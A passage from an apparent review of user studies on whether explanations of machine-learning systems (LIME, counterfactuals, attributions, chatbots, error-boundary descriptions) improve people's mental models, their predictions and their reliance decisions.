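| Total | 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

Most of the difference comes from words with no obvious link to the topic. A person would ignore such words, so learning that the classifier uses them corrects the usual assumption that software processes text as people do. But during the test, users of the full program also had a sheet showing the important words for the new topics, and the control group did not. Some of the four-point gap may therefore reflect reading the sheet. Folder size is a cleaner test because a list of words does not show it. Users of the full program scored only 1.8 out of 8 on it, and their lead over the control group was not significant, although the bar chart had been on screen for half an hour.

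The comparison also combined two changes, because users of the full program could both see the explanations and edit the words. Their better classifiers may have come more from the editing than from understanding how the program worked. Kulesza and colleagues report that people with higher test scores also had better classifiers (a correlation of 0.28). But that correlation pools both groups, so it would appear even if the full program had improved test scores and classifiers separately. Separating the effects of explanation and editing would require a third group that could see the explanations but not edit the words. The researchers suspect that this would frustrate people, which is plausible and would have been worth measuring.

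### Six weeks outside a manager's door

EluciDebug's users had only one task to attend to. In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) instead studied people who encountered an AI system during their ordinary work. The system estimated whether four managers in a university's human resources department were free to talk, and displayed its estimate outside each office on a scale from red to green. It relied on signs such as typing, mouse movement and the sound of talking. It had learned what these signs meant for each manager from three months of hourly reports by the managers on how interruptible they were.

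Over the six weeks, the researchers repeatedly interviewed eight people who worked for these managers about how they thought the system operated. The display in one building showed only the colour, while the display in the other also listed up to three signs that had contributed most to the current estimate, with captions such as "talking detected".

On average, the eight workers' beliefs about what the system could sense became more accurate, mainly because they dropped wrong guesses. They named about two real inputs both at the start and at the end. The captions made no detectable difference. People who learned of an input from the display had usually forgotten it by the next interview, unless it was sound. Their reasons for dropping a guess were not always good. One person correctly ruled out cameras because they seemed "too Big Brother". Another wrongly ruled out microphones because the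 colour had not changed after she talked in her manager's office.

Participants hardly changed their beliefs about how the system turned these inputs into a colour. Two people thought it followed a fixed list of rules, two thought it recognised activities and ranked them by importance, and three thought it compared current activity with a past average, which was closest to the truth. Two of those three had never seen the captions. The eighth person believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand with a kind of remote control. This person saw the captions but thought they were the manager's reasons for choosing the colour. When the display was red although the manager was free, this person explained that she had forgotten to change it.

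Eight people in two buildings, with different managers in each, are too few to show that the captions were useless. But it makes sense that the captions didn't help, because "talking detected" fits all four theories equally well, so people had no reason to abandon a wrong one. Tullio and colleagues concluded that people needed higher-level information, such as the fact that the system had learned from past records.

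### Letting users experiment and ask questions

Interactive explanations might correct such theories more effectively because users can test their own ideas. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier results as mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that interactive explanations improved tested understanding but took people longer, while Bove and colleagues found that they raised satisfaction without improving understanding. Kölmel and colleagues also point out that the interactive version in such comparisons usually gives people more information than the static one, so any benefit might come from the extra information.

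In their own experiment, they tried to give every group the same information. Sixty-four students, most of whom knew something about AI, had 30 minutes to work out which of five inputs, labelled A to E, affected a classifier's output. The correct answer was A, B and C. Students could choose from ten cases and request ten counterfactuals at a time for each, as often as they liked. One group received counterfactuals generated with fixed settings. For a second group, the software changed the settings at random with each request. The third group had sliders to control how readily each input changed, and could exclude an input altogether. All three groups had unlimited access to the same kind of information, although different settings produce different counterfactuals.

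People with sliders explored about twice as much as people with fixed settings, but learned no more. Average test scores for understanding were 7.7 out of 10 with fixed settings, 7.7 with random settings and 7.4 with sliders. The slider group reported the most frustration. Despite similar scores, people with fixed settings rated their own understanding highest, at 4.3 out of 7, compared with 3.1 in the slider group.

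With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. The task was also fairly easy, which left little room for improvement. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that control over an explanation improves understanding by itself. A slider is useful to people who have a hypothesis to test, which beginners may not have yet.

A chatbot is easier for beginners to use because they can ask questions in their own words. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger et al., 2026) tested one with 42 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Everyone saw a model's prediction and graphs of how temperature, wind, time of day and other factors affected it. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so some graphs were implausible, such as one that showed demand rising in high winds. Half the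 participants could ask a chatbot about the graphs, and the other half had a fixed page of questions and answers.

After a practice phase, both groups answered questions about the model without help. The chatbot group got 50% right and the other group 47%, compared with 20% for guessing. The groups also did about equally well at predicting rentals and at identifying where the model was wrong. Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a larger study to change these results much, but by a rough calculation, their data are compatible with anything from a 9-point disadvantage for the chatbot to a 15-point advantage. Participants made only modest use of the help, and the graphs may have been clear enough without it. Neither group practised without help, so the study cannot show whether either kind was useful.

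*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) offers a more specific reason why a chatbot may fail to improve a user's mental model. The researchers interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score: feature attributions, a counterfactual, and curves that showed how the score would change if one detail changed. They correctly understood most of what these showed. But when they wanted to know something that an explanation did not contain, they worked out an answer anyway, seldom noticing that the information was missing.

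All nine, for example, thought the shape of a detail's curve showed how much that detail had affected the applicant's score. But a steep curve for income shows that the score would move if income changed, not how much the applicant's present income had raised or lowered it. All nine also assumed that one applicant's curves would hold for other applicants, so they formed a mistaken belief about the whole system from a local explanation.

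More explanations did not reliably correct these errors. When participants saw all three explanations on a dashboard, they tended to pick a favourite and either ignore the others or use them to confirm what they already thought. A chatbot that answered each question with the appropriate explanation did little better. One participant read the proper importance scores but still preferred to get the same information from the curves. The chatbot had given the right answer but did not explain what was wrong with the participant's earlier one.

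Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says so, gives the reason, and then provides an explanation that can. The design draws on research showing that students give up misconceptions more readily when a text states the mistaken belief and explains why it is wrong than when it only presents the correct one. In an online study with 316 people, the new chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation did not support. This measures how well people understand explanations, but not whether they can predict what the model will do.

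The same principle might have helped the office worker who believed in the remote control. Unlike the message "talking detected", a line saying that the computer chose the colour and the manager could not change it would have directly contradicted that theory.

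## Explanations of single predictions

Developers often explain only one output at a time. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues point out in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* that this leaves users to build their own understanding of the whole system. Whether they succeed depends partly on how the software produces each explanation.

### How LIME explains one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a feature attribution method that works with any classifier because it only needs to run the classifier and record its outputs. It relies on the idea that even a very complicated model may behave simply for inputs close to one particular case. LIME works in five steps:

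1. It divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a review or patches of similar pixels in a photo.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies by removing parts at random. In a photo, a removed patch turns grey.
3. It runs the model on every copy.
4. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance.
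5. It looks for a simple sum of scores, one for each part that is present, that comes closest to the model's outputs. "Closest" means the smallest total of weight × (model's output − sum of scores)². A limit on the number of parts keeps the explanation short.

In an invented example, a model gives the two-word review "not good" a 10% chance of being positive. It gives "good" alone 90%, "not" alone 30% and an empty review 50%. The weights are 1 for the original, 0.5 for each one-word copy and 0.1 for the empty one. The best fit starts at 90 points, with a score of −68 for "not" and −8 for "good". The total is 14%, close to the model's 10%.

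The negative score for "good" looks odd but is right for this review, because removing the word raises the model's output from 10% to 30%. If all four copies had equal weight, "good" would score +10. So the sign of a score can depend on LIME's definition of closeness, and users do not see that definition.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations were sound by training simple models that used at most ten features for any one case. LIME found more than 90% of those features. The researchers acknowledge that LIME can fail when a model behaves in a complicated way even on inputs close to the case being explained, or when the parts LIME divides the case into can't express the model's reason. For example, if a model labels photos "retro" because of their sepia tint, no set of patches can explain why. Random sampling is another source of error. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME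 fairly robust to it, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty.

### From one case to the rule

A user who concludes from "not good" that "good" counts against a review will be wrong about most reviews that contain the word. To learn the model's rule, she has to see "good" in several contexts and notice that its score changes, because LIME does not make that comparison for her.

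Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure for choosing which cases to show. It calculates each feature's overall importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute scores across all cases. It then repeatedly picks the case whose features add the most importance not covered by the cases already picked. Once the user has seen one document in which the word "Posting" mattered, a second document that shows only "Posting" adds nothing.

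"Why Should I Trust You?" tested whether explanations help people choose between two classifiers that separated writing about Christianity from writing about atheism. One scored 94.0% on the original test data but only 57.3% on new web pages, because it relied on accidental clues such as "Posting", a word from message headers. The other scored 88.6% on the test data and 69.0% on the new pages. Online workers who saw explanations of a few documents were good at picking the classifier that would do better on new pages, and they did better still when the paper's procedure for selecting examples had chosen the documents. This result is useful, but recognising that a classifier relies on irrelevant words is easier than predicting what it will do.

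A smaller experiment came closer to testing mental models. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, ten photos with the classifier's outputs, and then the same photos with LIME's highlighting. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three. No comparison group looked at the photos twice without highlighting, but the increase is large. The conditions were also close to ideal for highlighting, since a single, easily visible cue explained every output.

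Users more often have to work out for themselves what they can conclude from an explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people explanations of models that predicted the risk of disease. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it could settle and one that it could not. One chart showed how a patient's result would change with two of her measurements, and 85% of participants read it correctly. Most participants also thought the chart could settle whether those two measurements were the most influential ones, but it could not.

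Counterfactuals were harder to read, with 53% correct, but less misleading. Only 39% recognised what they could not infer from a counterfactual, though this was the best result for any of the four types of explanation. Participants who drew unsupported conclusions were more confident than those who saw that they could not tell. The correct answer to these questions was always "cannot infer", so some errors may come from people's reluctance to choose that option.

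Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing explanations so that each corrects the likely misreading of the other. If a feature attribution lists cholesterol as the largest factor in a patient's predicted heart attack risk, she may believe that lowering her cholesterol is enough. A counterfactual could show her that a small drop in blood pressure and more exercise would together change the prediction. The researchers have not yet tested the idea on users, but an earlier experiment included a similar combination.

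### Tests with income records and film reviews

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The study used separate test cases, a baseline round without explanations, and a balanced mix of correct and incorrect outputs. Participants had to predict the network's output for every case, because people who can skip hard cases look more accurate than they are.

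Before seeing explanations, participants predicted about 63% of outputs correctly for film reviews and 71% for income records. The table shows how many percentage points each method added. The last two columns regroup the same 2,166 predictions by type of test.

| Method | What the user sees | Income records | Film reviews | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
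| LIME | Scores for five features | +11.25 | +0.99 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | A condition that makes the same output very likely | +5.01 | +1.71 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | The most similar stored case and the features that mattered for the match | +1.68 | +3.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Decision boundary | A series of edits that ends in a different output | +5.27 | −1.93 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | All four combined | +0.33 | +3.80 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

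Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME on income records (p = 0.014) and prototypes in counterfactual simulation (p = 0.032). No method clearly helped with film reviews. Even if no explanation had any effect, 20 comparisons would produce about one significant result on average, and Hase and Bansal report no correction for this. The simplest correction would require p to be below 0.0025. That is too strict here because the columns overlap, but neither result would pass even a correction for ten comparisons.

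The number of predictions also makes the study look larger than it is. The students completed 39 tests across ten combinations of method and data, so the result for LIME on income records probably comes from three or four people. That result is promising but needs a larger study. The results for film reviews are just as uncertain, as they are compatible with LIME improving predictions by ten points or making them worse by almost as much.

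Individual cases suggest when an explanation helps. In one case, the model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. Participants had to predict its output after an edit that replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment". LIME had scored "funny" and "moment" as positive and "sucks" as negative, so a careful reader could infer that the output would stay the same. Participants got five of six answers right with LIME or prototype explanations, compared with three of six before seeing them.

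In another review, changing "bittersweet" to "teary" made the output negative, and neither the Anchor nor the LIME explanation had identified what the output depended on. The Anchor explanation was only that the output would stay positive as long as the review contained "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the edited version. LIME had given every listed word a tiny score, with no indication that changing them would matter.

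The composite explanation combined a feature attribution and a counterfactual, the pair that Xuan, Sokol and colleagues recommend, with two other explanations. Participants rated it among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions. Because of the two additional explanations, this result is not a fair test of a carefully chosen pair, but it is a reason to doubt that users will combine several explanations correctly without help.

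### A model that only adds up words

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave people more opportunity to learn. In the study, 173 online workers tried to predict whether a classifier would label a hotel review genuine or fake. People can barely tell the difference (about 60% correct), while the classifiers were right almost 90% of the time, so workers could not predict the labels well just by judging the reviews themselves.

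After each guess, workers edited the review to make the classifier less confident in its answer. During training, most groups saw highlighted words, and the highlighting and the classifier's output updated as they typed. Workers got a test review without highlighting after every two training reviews, so they did not have to remember what they had learned for long.

One classifier was a linear model, which adds up a weight for every word. Workers who saw these weights correctly predicted 54.5% of its outputs, compared with 53.1% for workers who did not. The other classifier used BERT, an early language model. Workers correctly predicted 57.1% of its outputs without explanations, 56.4% with LIME and 56.6% with another attribution method, integrated gradients. None of these differences was significant. Guessing would have given about 50%, so even the groups that could experiment freely learned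 little about predicting the outputs.

The result for the linear model is the most informative because its highlighting showed the real weights, so unsound explanations cannot be the reason that people failed. In every group that had highlighting, workers edited highlighted words far more often than chance would predict, so they did not ignore it. A more likely reason is that a long review contains many words that each raise or lower the total slightly. Someone who remembers that "my" and "family" suggest a fake review still cannot add up the effects of all the other words.

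Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT and gave one group of workers its 20 strongest words for each label, as well as highlighting based on its weights. Workers could use these words when editing, because an edit needs only a few effective ones. In test reviews, this group reversed 31.6% of BERT's outputs, compared with 12.4% for the group without explanations and 7.7% for the LIME group. Yet it predicted BERT's output for unedited reviews with only 55.7% accuracy, no better than the other groups.

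The word lists were a partial global explanation. With them, workers didn't have to collect important words from one review after another, and they learned which words would push the output in each direction. This improved their mental models in a way that a prediction test alone would not have detected.

### How sound does an explanation need to be?

People can fail even with perfectly sound explanations. Baer and colleagues tested how much soundness matters. They could control it exactly because they generated both the curves and the AI's answers by computer. A peak or valley that filled 15% of each curve determined the answer, and the rest of the curve had similar bumps that had no effect on it. In the fully sound condition, the highlighting covered the peak or valley that determined the answer. In the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted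 region was correct. About 50 people saw each version. They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback.

| Soundness | Mean accuracy | Named the right rule | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | .625 | 17 of 51 | not reported in the text |
| 70% | .544 | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | .525 | 2 of 48 | 37% |

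Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% soundness than at 100%. It could fall little further between 70% and 55%, because it was already close to the .500 expected from guessing. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 15 points to a gain of about two. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% soundness. Their results fit both a threshold and a steady decline that stops once people are guessing.

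The average of .690 combines 23 people who predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly with the others, many of whom stayed close to chance. At 70% and 55% soundness, nobody got more than 15 right. Less sound explanations therefore mostly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

Seventeen people named the right rule at 85% soundness and 14 did at 100%, but only eight of the 17 predicted well, compared with 12 of the 14. The other nine at 85% may have known that peaks and valleys mattered but been unable to tell which one the shifted highlighting referred to. Across all the groups, 23 participants described only the highlighting, not the shape of the curve, when asked what pattern the AI used.

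As explanations became less sound, perceived understanding fell much less than accuracy. Between full and 55% soundness, participants' advantage over guessing shrank from 19 points to 2.5, while the share who said they understood the AI fell by about a third. Participants' ratings of their understanding were moderately related to accuracy when explanations were fully sound and mostly unrelated to it otherwise. When explanations are bad, people's sense of understanding is therefore a poor guide to whether they understand the AI.

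No group worked without highlighting, but such a group would probably have scored close to .500, because the meaningless bumps made the important one hard to find. If so, sound highlighting helped many people. But more than half of the participants did not predict well, even though the explanations were perfect and the rule was about as simple as possible.

### When users have the whole rule

Someone who can see the system's whole rule does not need to generalise from single cases. *Rules or Weights?* tested people in this situation with two classifiers, one for the quality of wines and one for whether mushrooms were edible, each based on six attributes. Some of the 340 participants saw a decision tree. Others saw a table of weights. They could multiply each weight by the matching attribute of the wine or mushroom and add up the results, and the sign of the total gave the classifier's answer.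 A third group saw either the tree or the table on each trial.

In the forward test, participants could see the explanation on some trials but not on others. People who had learned the tree predicted 78.7% of outputs for mushrooms when they could see it and 63.9% from memory. For wine, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. This makes sense because using a tree from memory requires recalling the right thresholds in the right order, while someone who remembers only that alcohol counts strongly in one direction can still make a reasonable guess.

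Neither format was better overall. Weights were better for wine when people worked from memory (72.3% against 63.9%), and the tree was better for mushrooms when people could see the explanation (78.7% against 65.6%). The researchers suggest this is partly because the attributes affect the output more linearly for wine than for mushrooms.

Participants then had to change one attribute to reverse the classifier's answer. For wine, they succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with the tree. These figures are not directly comparable with the forward scores, since a random edit does not have a 50% chance of success. But interviews with 24 students earlier in the study show why the task is harder.

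A person can predict an output from weights just by judging whether the total is positive or negative. Reversing the output requires her to work backwards from the total to find a change in the inputs that would flip its sign. One student had a total of 290 and a weight of 90 for a mushroom's height, so he divided the total by the weight and reduced the height by a little over 3. Another student lowered a wine's alcohol as far as the slider allowed and found that its weight was too small to change the result. In a decision tree, moving an input across a threshold leads to a different branch, but that branch may end in the same answer.

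People often avoided this effort by repeating an edit they had made before. The researchers built CoXAM, a computer model of users that chooses between such strategies based on the tradeoff between the chance of success and the time required. According to the model, people with the tree used this shortcut for about 43% of their edits, though it was the least successful strategy. CoXAM reproduced the pattern of human scores well. However, the researchers had fitted it to the same participants' answers, so its account of their reasoning is plausible but unproven.

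Another problem was that both explanations were simplified versions of a neural network and matched its output on 90% of the test cases. If a person uses an explanation to find the smallest change that should reverse the output, the changed case will be close to the explanation's decision boundary, but the network's boundary may be somewhere else. In CoXAM's simulations, larger changes succeeded more often. An explanation can therefore be accurate enough to predict ordinary cases but not to find the smallest change that would reverse an output, such as how much more a refused loan applicant would have to earn.

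These scores probably make the explanations look more helpful than they are, because the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed questions about how to read the screens. The study also had no group that never saw an explanation, so some of what participants learned may have come from the feedback they received after each forward prediction.

### Tables, text, images and curves

Every record in a table has the same columns, so a loan officer who reads 20 explanations sees income and debt in all of them and can gradually learn how much each one matters. In text, the important words change from case to case. Someone who has seen LIME's scores for the words in 16 film reviews may find none of the scored words in the next review. This would explain why LIME seemed to help with income records but not with film reviews.

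However, the evidence for that difference is weak. Hase and Bansal's study compared the two types of data under the same conditions, but by a rough calculation, the gap between LIME's gains of 11.25 and 0.99 points could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12). The wine and mushroom results also show that what works for one table may not work for another.

Highlighting marks part of an image without naming what is there, so the graduate students had to recognise the highlighted patches as snow and then realise that snow was the cue. That is easy when one familiar thing explains every output, and much harder when the model relies on a texture or a combination of shapes. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested feature attributions for images on 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios and found that the usefulness of the attributions varied widely between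 them.

According to Baer and colleagues, Colin and colleagues also found no clear link between computed measures of an explanation's soundness and people's ability to predict the model. On some sets of images, people did worse with explanations that scored higher. These findings are compatible with the results with curves, because Colin and colleagues compared real methods, which also differ in how cluttered their highlighting looks. People can also often make up for a poor explanation by recognizing what is in the image.

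Participants who looked at Baer and colleagues' curves had no such knowledge, so curves are good for measuring what an explanation contributes. But the results may not apply to an engineer who reads vibration charts every day. She could notice when the highlighting is slightly off and look at the peak next to it. She could also make the mistake of assuming that the AI uses the same peak she would, as people do when they expect an email sorter to go by the meaning of a message.

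## Whether explanations show users when the system is wrong

Someone who has to accept or reject an output needs to know whether it is right. She doesn't need to predict it, because it is already on the screen. A loan officer could learn to predict every refusal the bank's model makes and still not know which refused applicants would have repaid.

### The error boundary

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) defines a system's error boundary as a function that labels each case true if the system's output is correct and false if it isn't. This differs from a decision boundary, which separates one output from another, such as approvals from refusals. A user's mental model of the error boundary is a function that labels each case by whether she trusts the system with it. She may have to build this model from different information than the system uses. For example, a doctor may know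 that a patient skips medication, which the hospital's records don't show.

Where the two functions disagree, the user either follows the system when it is wrong, which is called overreliance, or overrules it when it is right.

Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 cases right. It is known to do badly on 25 of them, such as applicants with irregular incomes, and gets only 10 of those right, compared with 70 of the other 75. The user is right 80% of the time on any kind of case. If she decides the 25 difficult cases herself and leaves the rest to the system, she gets 20 right and the total is 90, compared with 80 for either of them alone.

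If she is mistaken about where the system fails, she might instead decide 25 of the other cases herself. She gets 20 of those right, but the system would have gotten about 23 (25 × 70/75), so the total correct falls to about 77. She decides 25 cases herself in both situations, so the 13-point difference comes entirely from which cases she picks.

The gain also depends on her being more accurate than the system in the cases where it is weak. If irregular incomes are just as hard for her and she gets only 10 of the 25 right, knowing the error boundary doesn't help her unless she can get more information or ask a colleague.

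An update can make a good mental model out of date. Suppose a new version of the system is right in 85 cases, made up of 22 of the difficult 25 and 63 of the rest. A user who still decides the difficult 25 herself, and gets 20 of them right, now reaches only 83 correct decisions, down from 90, although the system has improved. Bansal and colleagues found in a separate experiment that a more accurate update can hurt the team's performance. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) therefore argues that developers should keep updates compatible with what users have learned to expect.

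### What makes an error boundary easy to learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, online workers played a game in which they checked objects on an assembly line for defects, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that computed the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and the button paid nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The rule for what counted as a defect was random, so workers could not judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed. They found out after every round whether they had chosen well, but never saw an explanation.

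On average, workers got better with practice. The researchers describe one worker whose Marvin failed on every small circle. After a costly mistake, she learned to overrule it on small red circles. This rule was correct but too narrow, and she kept accepting Marvin's answers on small blue ones. Later she overruled it on blue ones too, then made a mistake on a red one again. It took her about 45 rounds to realise that colour didn't matter.

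In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, workers earned less when Marvin failed under two conditions (for example, on red squares and on small circles) than when it failed under one. They generally also earned less when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible patterns to consider. When Marvin was always right outside its failure conditions and wrong 70% or 85% of the time within them, workers still improved, though more slowly at 70%. When it was also wrong 15% of the time outside those conditions, only about half of the workers made the better choice in any round, and this hardly changed with practice.

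That last condition is the most realistic, since few systems are perfect outside their known weak spots. But its result may partly reflect workers' caution. With errors on both sides, accepting Marvin's answer outside the weak area earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when Marvin never failed there. A worker who understood the pattern might decide that 1 cent wasn't worth the risk of losing 16. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which probably removed some honest people who had failed to learn and so made learning an error boundary look easier than it is.

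These experiments suggest that some systems are easier to oversee than others of equal accuracy, regardless of the explanations they give. A developer choosing between two equally accurate systems should prefer the one whose errors follow a simple pattern. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier work had compared how different patterns of error affect users.

Most explanations don't describe the error boundary. Bansal and colleagues point out that an explanation may describe how a system works but not when it will fail. They suggest explaining the error boundary, and *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) develops a similar idea, in which developers test a system, find the groups of cases it handles well or badly, and tell users. In the example above, they would tell users that the system is right about only 10 in 25 applicants with irregular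 incomes. Users then don't have to learn these patterns slowly, as Marvin's workers did, but the descriptions cover only the weaknesses that developers have found.

Users can benefit from knowing a system's weaknesses. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports that players of a strategy game who understood an AI's planted weaknesses could arrange their own units to avoid triggering them.

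### First impressions of a video search tool

Users who receive no such description learn where a system fails by seeing it fail, so the timing of the first failure may matter. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, tested this with 110 students who used a search tool to check whether kitchen staff followed rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Students searched 30 cooking videos for an action, an object and a location, and the tool sorted the videos into matches and non-matches. They could watch any video to see whether the tool was right.

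The tool was good at recognising some things, such as carrots, and bad at others, such as pineapples. Four rules depended on its strengths and four on its weaknesses. About half of the students began with the rules that depended on its strengths, and the rest began with the other four. About half of each group also received explanations when they opened a video. These showed which segments had led to the result, what the tool had detected in them and its confidence.

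| Outcome | Students who met weaknesses first | Students with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in checking the rules | Fewer | No significant difference |
| Estimates of the tool's accuracy where it was strong | Too low | No significant difference |
| Estimates of its accuracy where it was weak | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Predictions of its output for new images | No significant difference | No significant difference |
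| Confidence in those predictions | Lower, among students without explanations | Higher |

Students who saw the tool's strengths first estimated its competence more accurately, yet they made more errors in the task. A user who knows that a tool usually recognises carrots still can't tell which particular results are wrong, and has a reason to stop checking. Students who underestimated the tool seem to have relied more on their own eyes, and in this task being careful was more useful than having an accurate mental model.

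Nourani and colleagues attribute the difference in errors to first impressions, but tiredness could also have contributed. The task took about 20 minutes, and students who began with the weaknesses did the hard rules while they were fresh. A study could separate the two causes by giving everyone the same rules in the same order, after a short demonstration of either strengths or weaknesses.

Students correctly predicted 60% of the tool's outputs with or without explanations, when guessing would give 50%. Explanations did make them more confident, most clearly when they had seen the tool's weaknesses first. Seeing a system fail early should make people less sure that they can predict it, but the explanations seem to have restored the students' confidence without improving their predictions.

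Students given explanations needed fewer searches for each rule and did not make significantly more errors. The explanations may have made them more efficient, although Nourani and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis.

The tool's design also limited how much explanations could help students find errors. If the tool failed to spot a pineapple, it put the video in the list of videos that didn't match, which was usually much longer than the list of matches. Students had little reason to open that video, and they couldn't see the explanation without opening it.

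### When an explanation makes a wrong output more convincing

An explanation may make a wrong output more convincing, even to users who look directly at that output. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using their CVs and a system's suitability scores. Three scores were accurate, and the other three were 40% lower than the applicant's true suitability, as the researchers had defined it. Half of the participants also saw explanations of the scores.

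Participants who saw explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than participants who didn't, while explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate. The researchers had expected the opposite, that explanations would expose inaccurate scores by drawing attention to conflicts between the score and the CV. Participants did adjust the inaccurate scores more than the accurate ones, so they had noticed something was wrong. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that explanations can persuade people that an output is good and give them a feeling of understanding. Rismani and colleagues found a similar pattern with their writing assistant, where people who understood the assistant better let more of its mistakes through.

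### What users learn from explanations they already agree with

Explanations can also lead people to reject outputs that are right. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, had 607 people play an investment game. In each round, an investor could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a borrower. The investor ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study, and investors saw ten of each borrower's traits, such as patience, competitiveness and agreeableness.

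Participants first made decisions about ten borrowers without help. They then made 20 more decisions with an AI system that predicted whether each borrower would repay, and half of the participants also saw LIME scores for the ten traits. Finally, they decided about the original ten borrowers again without help. Nobody learned the outcome of any decision until the end. The table shows how often they made the more profitable choice.

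| Group | Alone at first | With the system | Alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The LIME scores showed that the system relied mostly on competitiveness, which counted against a borrower, and patience, which counted in favour. Participants already judged both traits this way to a slight degree, and did so much more strongly after seeing the explanations. After the system was removed, they still gave competitiveness about two and a half times as much weight as at the start. The scores also showed that agreeableness, the trait participants had relied on most, had little effect on the system's predictions. Participants gave it less weight while the explanations were on screen, then returned to their earlier weighting.

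Most of the damage came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the system predicted that one of them would repay, participants who saw explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those who saw only the prediction. Participants with explanations made the right choice in 53.5% of these cases, compared with 78.9% for the other group. In each group, the share of predictions overruled and the share of right choices add up to almost exactly 100%, which implies that overruling the system was a mistake practically every time.

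A likely reason is that participants counted competitiveness twice. The system had already taken it into account when it predicted that the borrower would repay, so participants who saw a long negative bar for competitiveness and marked the borrower down for it were penalizing the borrower again. The explanation accurately described how the system worked, but these participants used it to reject the system's advice where that advice was most reliable.

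The second experiment tested 153 professionals from the German real-estate industry, who estimated asking prices for apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne. The apartments differed only in city, whether they had a balcony, and the local share of Green Party voters. Participants first stated how much they thought each attribute raised or lowered the price per square metre. They then priced eight apartments with no help, with a system's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP scores, and finally stated their beliefs again.

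Experts who saw explanations changed their beliefs by an average of €299, compared with about €165 in the other two groups. The size of the change depended on whether the explanation agreed with what they already believed. Bauer and colleagues counted a SHAP score as confirming a belief if both had the same sign, for example if the expert believed that a balcony raised the price and its SHAP score was positive. They estimated that a SHAP score €1,000 higher raised the expert's later belief by about €470 if it confirmed the earlier belief and €300 if it contradicted it. Among experts who were confident in their earlier belief, the figures were about €450 and €145. Among the less confident, the difference was smaller and not significant.

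Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits one's existing beliefs and discount the rest. They argue that a rational learner would give a score the same weight whether or not it fit her beliefs, but this holds only if she is sure how reliable the source is. An experienced agent who is confident that balconies raise prices has some reason to doubt a system that disagrees, just as she would doubt a new colleague who disagreed. Still, the investment game shows that the same tendency can leave people worse off.

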